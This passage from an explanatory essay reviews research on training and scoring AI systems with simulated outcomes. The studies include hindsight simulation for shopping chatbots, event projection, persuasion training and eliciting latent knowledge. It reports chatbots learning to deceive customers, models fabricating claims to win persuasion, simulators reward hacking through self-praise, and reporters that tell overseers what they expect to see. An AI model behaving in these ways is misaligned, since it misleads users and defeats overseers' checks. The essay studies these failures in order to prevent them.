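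The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model. For each comparison, the simulated customer visited two shops with different chatbots and chose the service it preferred, either immediately or after learning the outcome. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice, used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on another 1,200 examples.

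They trained the chatbot with two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then has the chatbot generate new answers and reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons.

### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

With immediate feedback, customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their purchases got worse. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. The customer learns only part of the outcome in partial hindsight and all of it in full hindsight.

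| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would have had a utility of 0, so chatbots trained on immediate feedback left customers worse off than having no chatbot at all. Training with PPO hurt customers more than training with DPO, probably because PPO kept searching for new answers that would please them. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern of rising satisfaction and falling utility when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses.

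Full hindsight raised utility only a little further, but one conversation shows the kind of error that partial hindsight can miss. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, and a third cost $584 but had no information about its racks. The chatbot, trained with partial hindsight, said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so a customer who learned nothing about the other machines would have no reason to complain, and the feedback could not penalise the chatbot for leaving out the $770 model. The customer paid $180 more than necessary, which made the true utility 770/950, or 0.81.

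Training in the shop also changed how the models handled other subjects. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight training. The drop after immediate feedback suggests that learning to mislead customers about televisions can make a model less truthful in general.

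### Tests with real people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with Llama-3-8B chatbots. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Each of the ten shopping scenarios had ten people per chatbot. The researchers told the participants which feature they needed. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

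| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The first version of the paper, *RLHS* (January 2025), also reports that the rate of false claims across the ten scenarios fell from 80% to 0%.

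These large differences are the best evidence that training on simulated customers can help real ones. But they rest on fewer conversations than the number of participants suggests. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so people in the same scenario who asked the same chatbot the same question got the same answer. The study is closer to a comparison of ten pairs of conversations than of 200 independent ones. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

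A further study checked whether the simulated customer was realistic. For each of ten scenarios from the training data, the researchers asked 30 people which of two shops they preferred. The majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. The majority's agreement is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios the true rate could still be as low as about 70%. It is also weak evidence about harder choices, because almost anyone would prefer a shop that sold them the right television.

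### Using the AI's own world model

Liang and colleagues claim that their result holds "even if the observed outcomes are sampled from the AI's own world model". If so, developers would not need a simulator more capable than the chatbot they are training, which would be very useful for training systems that already know more than their evaluators.

They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with Llama-2-7B, the same model as the chatbot. After PPO training, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger world model and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but most of the benefit remained.

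The argument for the claim is that the world model is never given the conversation. A chatbot can persuade a customer that a 4K television is 8K, but this does not change what the world model predicts about the television, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the evaluator's expectations. This is an improvement on RLHF, and it doesn't require the world model to be perfect.

But the chatbot still influences which purchase the world model evaluates. In an invented example, a world model wrongly predicts that refurbished fridges last as long as new ones:

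| Advice the customer follows | Predicted benefit | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new fridge | 10 | 10 |
| Buy a refurbished fridge | 30 | −20 |

The prediction for a refurbished fridge is 30 whatever the chatbot says about it, so the error is independent of the advice, as Liang and colleagues require. This independence stops the chatbot from creating new errors in the evaluation, but the chatbot can still benefit from existing ones. Training will therefore favour chatbots that steer customers towards refurbished fridges. It might even reward false claims about them, since a customer who expects a good fridge and then sees a good simulated outcome has no reason to give a low rating.

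The shopping experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because their outcomes were so easy to predict. The first version of *RLHS* describes the system as giving customers "ground truth information about the outcome", while the later version describes a world model that simulates it. Both report the same main results, so simulating the outcome may have involved little more than looking up whether the television was 8K. Predicting whether a course will lead to a job, or whether an investment will pay off, is a much harder test.

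The paper's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover errors in the world model either. It concerns the horizon. If the simulation stops after *N* steps, the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots is wrong by at most

$$
\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}
$$

where γ is the discount factor and *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a simulation with *N* = 50 is wrong by at most 0.05. But this bounds only the utility that would have arrived after the simulation stopped. The proof assumes that the steps before then follow the world's own transition rule. If the world model is wrong about fridges, a longer simulation will not correct it.

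### Comparisons can make a world model worse

Developers could try to improve the world model by training it on comparisons too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found that this can make an accurate model's probabilities less accurate, even when every comparison is truthful.

Researchers trained a small language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it should not touch. They worked out the correct probabilities of 12 possible outcomes by running each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and positioning error. On new layouts, the model's estimate of the chance of an accident was off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then continued its training with a judge that picked whichever of two candidate outcomes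 was closer to what had happened. Afterwards, the model assigned 33 to 43% of its probability to outcomes that had not occurred in any of the 80 runs of that push.

The cause was the Bradley-Terry formula, the standard way to learn from comparisons, which also underlies DPO. It gives high values to outcomes that win comparisons, and an outcome can win without ever happening. Suppose a cube ends up on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half, but never in the middle. When it ends up on the right, the middle is closer to the cube's actual position than the left is, so the middle wins that comparison. When it ends up on the left, the middle likewise beats the right. Each position wins half its comparisons against each of the others, so the formula gives each a probability of one third.

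More comparisons would not help, because the formula converges to one third. Trained on the same comparisons, a method that accounted for the judge's rule put at most 1.4 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred.

The extra training distorted the world model's probabilities more than it harmed the robot's decisions. With a safety threshold chosen before that training, the robot rejected more safe pushes and lost about 3 percentage points of utility per decision. Choosing a new threshold recovered the loss, but required the true probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of misplaced probability remained, but the average loss of utility fell below 1 point. Shi and colleagues tested one task and one small model, and they trained the world model itself, whereas hindsight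 simulation trains the chatbot. Their result is therefore a warning about how to maintain a world model, not evidence of a fault in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

### Projecting events through a society

Advice to a company or a government can affect many people who never spoke to the chatbot, whereas a shopping conversation ends with one purchase. Sun and colleagues designed event projection to find these wider effects before the chatbot gives its final answer. They offered Medicare Part D as an example of such effects.

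The method starts with a user's request and the chatbot's first answer. A language model, which can be the chatbot itself, lists events that might follow if someone acted on the answer. It then lists events that might follow from those, and so on, to form a branching graph of causes and effects. Each event has a short description and three labels:

- its likelihood, given the events that led to it (low, medium or high)
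- its timing (days, months or years after the start)
- the severity of its effects on society (low, medium or high)

The search stops when it reaches a set depth or when every event at the latest level is unlikely. The system then ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the top ones. For each of these, a language model names the groups most affected, such as small business owners or rural communities, and describes the concerns they might have. The chatbot receives these descriptions with a summary of the most critical events and rewrites its answer.

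Each likelihood assumes that the earlier events have happened, so the labels can make distant events look more probable than they are. If each of five successive events has a 70% chance of following from the one before, all five might well be labelled "high", but the chance of reaching the fifth is only 17%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not model this uncertainty.

Simulating a graph of events for every answer is slow, so they also used the rewritten answers as training data. They took 12,000 prompts from an existing safety dataset and trained the chatbot with DPO, which minimises

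$$
-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(R_w)}{P_{\text{ref}}(R_w)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(R_l)}{P_{\text{ref}}(R_l)}\right]\right)
$$

*R<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer, here the rewritten one, and *R<sub>l</sub>* is a less preferred answer. *P*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer, and *P*<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the chatbot can move from its starting point. The formula's value falls as the chatbot becomes more likely to give the rewritten answer and less likely to give the other.

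The likelihood and severity labels help determine which events the chatbot receives, but they do not appear in this formula. A rewritten answer that averts a disaster therefore gets no more weight in training than one that averts an inconvenience. In this respect, event projection is further from the scoring loop than hindsight simulation, because it never turns simulated consequences into a score.

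### The win rates and who judged them

Sun and colleagues mostly used Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored as the chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to project events. Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored is an open model trained on data that excluded refusals. They compared the answers with those from other methods of improving responses, using 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of three safety datasets. One of the strongest alternatives was debate, in which several copies of a model discuss the answer. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses against debate.

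| Dataset | Vicuna, rewriting each answer | GPT-4o-mini, rewriting each answer | Vicuna, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92 / 6 / 2 | 99 / 1 / 0 | 33 / 61 / 6 |
| SafeRLHF | 76 / 10 / 14 | 61 / 21 / 18 | 57 / 32 / 11 |
| WildGuardMix | 54 / 21 / 25 | 50 / 11 / 39 | 36 / 43 / 21 |

The paper's headline figure, an average win rate above 70%, comes from rewriting each answer with a fresh simulation. The advantage was much smaller when the trained chatbot answered without a simulation. On average, it then won 42% of the comparisons with debate, tied 45% and lost 13%.

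The weakest results were on WildGuardMix, where many prompts hide a harmful request inside a long, innocent-looking story. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, 50 wins against 39 losses could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that the stories interfered with the projection of consequences. The event-projecting model reads both the request and the answer, so misleading wording can affect its predictions, whereas the world model in hindsight simulation does not see the conversation. If developers rewarded a chatbot directly for answers with harmless projected consequences, it could learn to make its answers sound harmless.

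GPT-4o decided every win, tie and loss by comparing the texts of two answers, so the evaluation relied on the kind of immediate judgement that event projection was meant to improve on. The judge and the event-projecting model also came from the same company, and may have similar standards for what counts as a safe answer. The datasets are a poor test of foresight. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, which a chatbot can refuse without simulating years of social change.

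For a more relevant test, Sun and colleagues created 100 prompts about subjects such as education, housing and relationships. None contains anything obviously harmful, and the task was to identify which ones could lead to harm if a person acted on the answer. Event projection improved accuracy by more than 20% compared with the alternatives.

This is the paper's most relevant result, but the answers counted as correct were also predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and a language model generated long-term consequences for each one. Human annotators checked whether the chains of events made sense, then chose the final labels, drawing partly on their own knowledge. A system that predicts consequences the way language models usually do would have an advantage on this test, even if its predictions were wrong.

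### A single check against history

The researchers checked the method against only one historical case, the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They wrote a prompt, without names or dates, in the voice of the head of a car company's engineering team who wanted software that could detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it. The chatbot's first answer explained how to build the software. The projected events included an investigation by regulators and a public outcry, and the rewritten answer advised strongly against the plan.

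The projection was right about the investigation and the outcry, but it was hardly a prediction, because the scandal became public in 2015 and the language model's training text would have included a lot of news about it. A request for software that cheats on emissions tests is recognizable even without the name Volkswagen. The researchers also chose the case themselves, and one success doesn't show how often the projected events would be wrong.

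Their error analysis doesn't provide that number either, because it gives each type's share of the errors, not how often errors occur. Of the errors they found in projected sequences, 71.6% were causal, meaning that one event would not plausibly lead to the next, and only 1.4% were factual. This suggests that the model's weakness is in cause and effect, which is what a simulator needs most.

Good projections did not always prevent harmful answers. In one example, a user planning a robbery asked how long to keep the getaway driver waiting. The feedback correctly identified the people who would be harmed. The rewritten response urged the user to reconsider but still answered the question.

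### Must the projecting model be aligned?

If Sun and colleagues are right that the model projecting events "doesn't need to be aligned or capable of judging the safety of responses", developers could use a capable but untrustworthy model to help make another model safe.

The claim is partly plausible, since a model that would readily help plan a fraud may still predict that frauds lead to investigations. But the model in their system also rates severity and speaks for the people affected, which requires some sense of what would matter to them. It also selects which events to include. A model that gave no weight to a group of people, or that favored a harmful plan, could leave the relevant events out of the graph, and then nothing in the graph would lead the chatbot to change its answer.

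The experiments do not test the claim, because GPT-4o-mini projected the events and OpenAI had already trained it to be safe. Some of the improvement in Vicuna's answers may have come from a safer model's advice. The results with GPT-4o-mini in both roles avoid this problem, but they show a smaller advantage on SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. An easy test would have been to have Vicuna, which had not been trained to refuse requests, project the events as well. That test would still not cover a model that is trying to mislead.

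### Later work on training with consequences

Some later work trains models to reason about consequences without running a simulator. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* reports that mainstream models show "consequence-blindness", judging requests by their wording instead of by what would result from answering them. It introduces CS-Chain-4k, a dataset of worked examples of reasoning about consequences. Models trained on it were better at resisting harmful requests in innocent wording, which are the weak point of event projection, and refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. This approach takes little compute, but the model learns to reason about consequences as the dataset describes them, without correction from simulated or real outcomes.

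Most other work in this area trains agents, language models that carry out tasks by using software. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model simulates the agent's environment, including replies from customers and software tools. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model also judges whether the agent succeeded and assigns a reward of 0 or 1. In a separate experiment, models trained on simulated examples scored higher on average than GPT-4 across several benchmarks. For office tasks, the researchers could also train an agent in the real software and compare it with one trained in simulation, a check that is not available for a simulated society.

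*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) comes closer to hindsight simulation because it trains an adviser on the results achieved by the agent it advises. The adviser reads the agent's work partway through a task and suggests what to do next. Training requires only the result of the task, not examples of good advice or ratings of individual steps. A four-billion-parameter adviser trained with one agent model also improved three others and helped on unfamiliar kinds of task. Because the outcome comes from the task itself rather than a world model's prediction, the fridge problem doesn't arise in the same form. The method works because the tasks finish quickly and a computer can check the result.

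Language models that simulate environments can learn to exploit the way they are scored. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a family of such simulators, using another language model to judge their predictions. After encountering what it calls "reward hacking through self-praise", it based part of the reward on fixed rules that check whether a prediction is correct, which the judge's biases cannot influence. It also tried rewarding predictions that a judge thought could have come from a real environment, but this training made very little progress, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

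Developers can also use simulation outside training. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) simulate a new model's conversations with users to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. They compared these estimates with misbehaviour in actual use and found them informative, even when the simulations started from public chat data instead of a company's private records. Sun and colleagues had no record of real outcomes to compare with their projected events, most of which would happen only if someone followed the advice.

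## Turning a simulated outcome into a score

Even if a simulator predicted every consequence correctly, a bad decision could still get the highest score, because the score also depends on how outcomes are measured. Different measures can rank the same simulated histories in opposite orders.

### Three measures of the same incomes

Suppose a perfect simulator predicts yearly incomes, in thousands, for a society of three people under two policies (all figures are invented):

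| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Policy B | 25 | 49 | 121 |

Here are the scores under three measures:

| Outcome measure | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 204 | 195 | A |
| Average utility, with utility as the square root of income | 7.33 | 7.67 | B |
| Equality times productivity | 108 | 99 | A |

The square root is a simple way to represent diminishing returns. Ana and Cleo each earn 21 more under B than under A, but this adds 3 units to Ana's utility and only 1 to Cleo's. Ben earns 51 less and loses 3 units, so total utility is 1 unit higher under B.

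More surprisingly, the policy that leaves Ana with almost nothing scores better on the last measure, which is one of the AI Economist's two objectives. For three people, the measure's formula simplifies to twice the lowest income plus the middle income. The highest income has no effect, because any rise in it increases inequality enough to cancel the gain in productivity. Ben's large loss under B therefore outweighs Ana's gain.

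The ranking also depends on how quickly returns diminish. The square root corresponds to an η of 0.5 in the AI Economist's utility formula. If returns diminished more slowly, with an η below about 0.24, policy A would also score highest on average utility. A better simulator could not settle these choices, because every score in the table already uses the correct incomes.

### Harm in fifty years

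The measure also has to compare effects at different times. Suppose a policy brings a benefit of 10 now and a harm of 30 in fifty years. A yearly discount rate *r* gives the harm a weight of 1/(1+*r*)⁵⁰.

| Discount rate | Weight of the harm | Discounted harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30.0 | −20.0 |
| 1% | 61% | 18.2 | −8.2 |
| 3% | 23% | 6.8 | +3.2 |
| 5% | 9% | 2.6 | +7.4 |

The policy changes from bad to good when the discount rate rises above about 2.2%. Rates that economists have proposed can also lead to opposite results. DICE's discount factor gives well-being in fifty years a weight of 47%, and Stern's gives it 95%. If the harm were 20 instead of 30, the policy would be good under DICE's factor and bad under Stern's. A simulation that stopped after ten years would leave the harm out of the score.

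A factual reason to discount money is that people may be richer in fifty years, so a given sum would matter less to them. DICE already accounts for this through diminishing utility. It also applies a discount factor that gives less weight to future people's well-being simply because they live later, and no observation of the economy can show whether that is right.

### Moloch's Bargain

Training a system on a measure that omits a harm can also lead it to cause that harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social-media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

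Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with short biographies, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose between the messages in each pair. The models then trained on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The table gives the results for the second version. The success column shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. The other columns show the share of messages before and after training in which GPT-4o detected a problem.

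| Setting and model | Success | Main harm | Second harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% | – |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2% | Populist language: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4% | Populist language: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% to 1.9% |
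| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% to 1.4% |

"Disinformation" here means any number that was not in the source. For example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, but a trained model's post put the toll at 80. A trained sales model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

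The harms usually rose with success, but the evidence is weaker than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. Its election figures come from different models. Some of the changes are also very small. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 9 to 13, while its sales barely rose. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to 49.

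El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models succeeded at least as well on average, and misrepresentation and populist language rose again. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Training for popularity can increase deception, but the size of the increase depends on the audience and the model.

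The audience saw only the messages, so it could not tell whether a claim was true. The simulation also ended when the audience chose, so the score counted the sale of a watch case but not the harm to a customer who bought it because of the silicone claim, opened the parcel and sent it back.

When El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, very close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. The simulator predicted the choices well but the outcome measure was still bad, so better predictions of what customers choose would not have fixed this. In Liang and colleagues' hindsight experiments, by contrast, customers learned what they had bought before they rated the chatbot.

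Much larger experiments with real people point to a similar conflict between persuasion and accuracy. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. More persuasive models tended to be less accurate, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

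### Putting the harm into the score

An obvious remedy is to subtract the harm from the score. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tried this in a game based on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who gave a probability of convicting after each of three exchanges.

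At first, the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved the juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The researchers then listed 11 kinds of misconduct, including fabrication, misrepresentation and threats, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind that a language model detected. This cut the number of kinds used per game by more than half, but the prosecutor's persuasiveness improved much less than without the penalty. The best results came from first training the prosecutor on honest arguments written by a stronger model and then applying the penalty.

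Other remedies did little unless the score also changed. Instructions about which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Wei and colleagues also taught the prosecutor to recognise fabricated evidence almost perfectly, but it still used about as many kinds of misconduct as before.

The penalty contains value judgements of its own. Subtracting 0.3 treats one kind of misconduct as equal to 30 percentage points of the juror's belief. Each kind also counts only once per game, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without a further penalty. Neither version of the score depends on whether the defendant is guilty.

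### Predicted readings and true states

In a simulator built from hand-written equations, every variable has a label, so the outcome measure can use the quantity that people care about. A learned world model may represent the world in millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Developers can read only its predictions of the kinds of data it was trained on, such as camera images or official statistics, so they may have to base the score on those predictions.

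A plan can improve its score by corrupting the measurements that the score is based on. For example, a government could reduce official unemployment by making it harder to register as unemployed. A model trained on the official figures might correctly predict that they would fall, and the plan would score well even if nobody had found a job.

The best-known version of this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating complicated machinery. A learned model predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it has been stolen. The model's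 prediction would be accurate, and the video would look perfect to people even though the diamond was gone.

More cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable system might find a way to make them all show a false scene. Christiano and colleagues would rather get the missing information from the model itself. A model that correctly predicts the video from a rigged camera probably represents the rigging somewhere in its calculations. The problem of getting the model to report such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge.

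The natural approach is to train a "reporter", an addition to the model that reads its internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers for training only when they understand what happened, and two kinds of reporter would get all of those questions right. One is a direct translator, which reports what the model's calculations indicate about the diamond, and the other is a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favors the human simulator because it can reproduce those mistakes.

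### Attempts to get an honest answer

Christiano and colleagues tested each proposed solution by trying to think of a case in which it would fail. Some proposals improve the training answers. Someone could operate the vault while trying to fool colleagues, and then say what had really happened. AI assistants could also teach people more about how the vault works. But the reporter could then simulate a better-informed person, and the system might still rig the camera using physics that this person did not know. People could go further and adopt whatever description of the world gives the best predictions, but that description might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

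Other proposals penalise reporters for how they reach their answers. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because looking up a fact in the model seems simpler than imitating a person's whole chain of reasoning. But if the model's description of the world is large and strange enough, translating it could be harder than imitating a person.

Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on the last stages of the model's calculations, because a human simulator seems to need the finished video. Christiano and colleagues found a case where this can fail too. Suppose a thief rigs the camera first and takes the diamond later. Before calculating whether the theft will succeed, the model can calculate that people will notice nothing, so a dishonest reporter can use that earlier result and avoid the penalty.

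They also considered checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many similar situations. A dishonest reporter might learn to appear consistent, but they thought this objection was far from conclusive and left the proposal open. In 2021, Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that one kind of training cannot be guaranteed to produce an honest system. The theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour and does not favour one system over another that performs equally well. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, such training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of an honest one, even if every verdict during training was correct. If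 the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be dishonest in this way.

The theorem does not show how likely dishonesty is when the training verdicts are correct, and it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, pursued such a method in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The proposed method learns how the model normally comes to predict an image of the diamond, and raises an alarm when the model makes the same prediction for a different reason. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will answer as an ideal evaluator would want. This may make honesty more likely, but training on behaviour alone can't guarantee it.

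The vault problem therefore has no general solution yet. Until it has one, a simulator is safer for scoring if people can read and check the quantities the score depends on, even if the rest is a black box.

### Who chooses the measure

So far, the designers of these systems have usually chosen the measure. Zheng and colleagues point out that with reinforcement learning the designer can use any objective, even one too complicated to analyse mathematically. This removes a restriction economists used to face, and it leaves more to the designer's judgement. In choosing a formula, the designer decides whose incomes count, how quickly returns diminish, how much the future matters and which harms to include. If the formula is published, outsiders can inspect it and object to it.

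Voters can choose between outcomes without agreeing on a formula. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each voted for whichever policy paid them more, policy B would win by two votes to one, and Ben would lose half his income. A vote shows which policy most voters prefer, but not how much each of them gains or loses. It also leaves out children and people not yet born, who would bear much of the harm in fifty years.

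A score based on votes depends on what the voters know. El and Zou's simulated voters saw only campaign statements, so a model could win them over with invented numbers. In Koster and colleagues' redistribution game, players voted on the rules after playing under them, which made it much harder to win their votes with an empty promise.

The people a decision affects often know about harms that designers and most voters would miss. Patients whose drug plan refused a refill could have told the designers of Medicare Part D to count interrupted treatment. Affected groups are therefore well placed to decide which harms the measure should include, but less so to decide how much those harms should weigh against benefits to other people. Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected. Giving every group a veto would avoid the weighing but could block every policy, since Ana would veto policy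 A and Ben would veto policy B.

A minimum standard is less drastic. If the three agreed that nobody should have an income below 20, they would reject policy A, whichever measure they used to compare the remaining policies. Designers can also score each decision under several measures before anyone chooses a measure. If one decision scores best under every measure, people can accept it without agreeing on which to use. If the best-scoring decision depends on the measure, as it does here, they should see the predicted incomes as well as the scores.

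## Why optimisation finds a simulator's errors

Even when everyone accepts the outcome measure, the scores contain the simulator's errors. A decision can rank first because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and the more decisions are compared, the more the simulator tends to overrate the winner.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a developer uses an unbiased simulator to score equally good tax schedules. Each score is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the simulator overrates the best-scoring schedule by an average of about 1.5*s* when there are 10 schedules, 2.5*s* when there are 100, and 3.2*s* when there are 1,000.

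Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A manager who always funds the project with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

The curse weakens when the candidates differ in true value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, with estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equally good, the chosen option's true value was on average 0.85 below its estimate. When each option was better than the next by 1, the average shortfall was 0.54, and the best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time. With gaps of 2, the figures were 0.21 and 92%. These results come from their 2007 correction. A mistake in the original paper's simulation had produced shortfalls of 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases.

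A high score is evidence of a good decision, but it exaggerates how good the decision is. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each score towards what such decisions usually achieve, and moves less reliable scores further. In an invented example, the true values of tax schedules vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A familiar schedule scores 5, with a typical error of 1, and a radical one scores 8, with a typical error of 3. The corrected estimates are 5 × 4/(4+1) = 4 for the familiar schedule and 8 × 4/(4+9) = about 2.5 for the radical one, so the familiar schedule is the better choice despite its lower score. Pessimistic planning also lowers the scores of uncertain decisions. Both methods require knowing how large the errors are, which is hardest for a policy nobody has tried.

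Errors do less harm when they are the same for every candidate. A wrong growth rate might inflate every schedule's score by the same amount, which makes the forecasts wrong without changing which schedule scores highest. If three quarters of the errors' variance is common to all the candidates, the part that differs has half the standard deviation, and the overrating of the best of 1,000 falls from 3.2*s* to 1.6*s*. But a single flaw in the simulator can produce different errors for different candidates, as the missing side streets do in the congestion example.

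Rare, large errors do much more harm than normal ones. Suppose the simulator is exactly right about 999 decisions in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by 32*s*, perhaps because of a bug. The standard deviation is still about *s*, but the average overrating of the winner grows very differently:

| Equally good candidates | Normal errors | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5*s* | 0.3*s* |
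| 100 | 2.5*s* | 3*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | 20*s* |

A developer who tried ten decisions would have a 99% chance of missing the bug, but a search through thousands would almost certainly find it.

Reinforcement learning also searches in a more directed way than picking the best of a random batch. If a simulator scores one decision slightly too high, training can lead from there to decisions with more inflated scores. The simulated workers in the AI Economist found ways to game their taxes through this kind of search, and a planner can find a simulator's errors in the same way.

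### Model exploitation and reward hacking

Overrating alone need not lead to a bad choice. If all the schedules are equally good, picking an overrated one costs nothing but disappointment. The damage comes when a worse decision overtakes a better one, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on that. A simulator is exploitable, for a given set of decision rules and a given outcome measure, if the set contains two rules π and π′ for which

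$$J_{\text{world}}(\pi) > J_{\text{world}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

Here *J* is the expected discounted return, calculated once with the world's transition rule and once with the simulator's.

The definition follows one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, where the two rankings come from the outcome measure the designer wrote down and the one the designer wanted. A sales model that wins customers with a false claim is reward hacking, because the predicted sales are accurate but sales were the wrong thing to measure. Choosing a congestion charge that scores well because the simulator has no side streets is exploiting the simulator. The designer was right to measure hours of delay, but the simulator's prediction of them was wrong.

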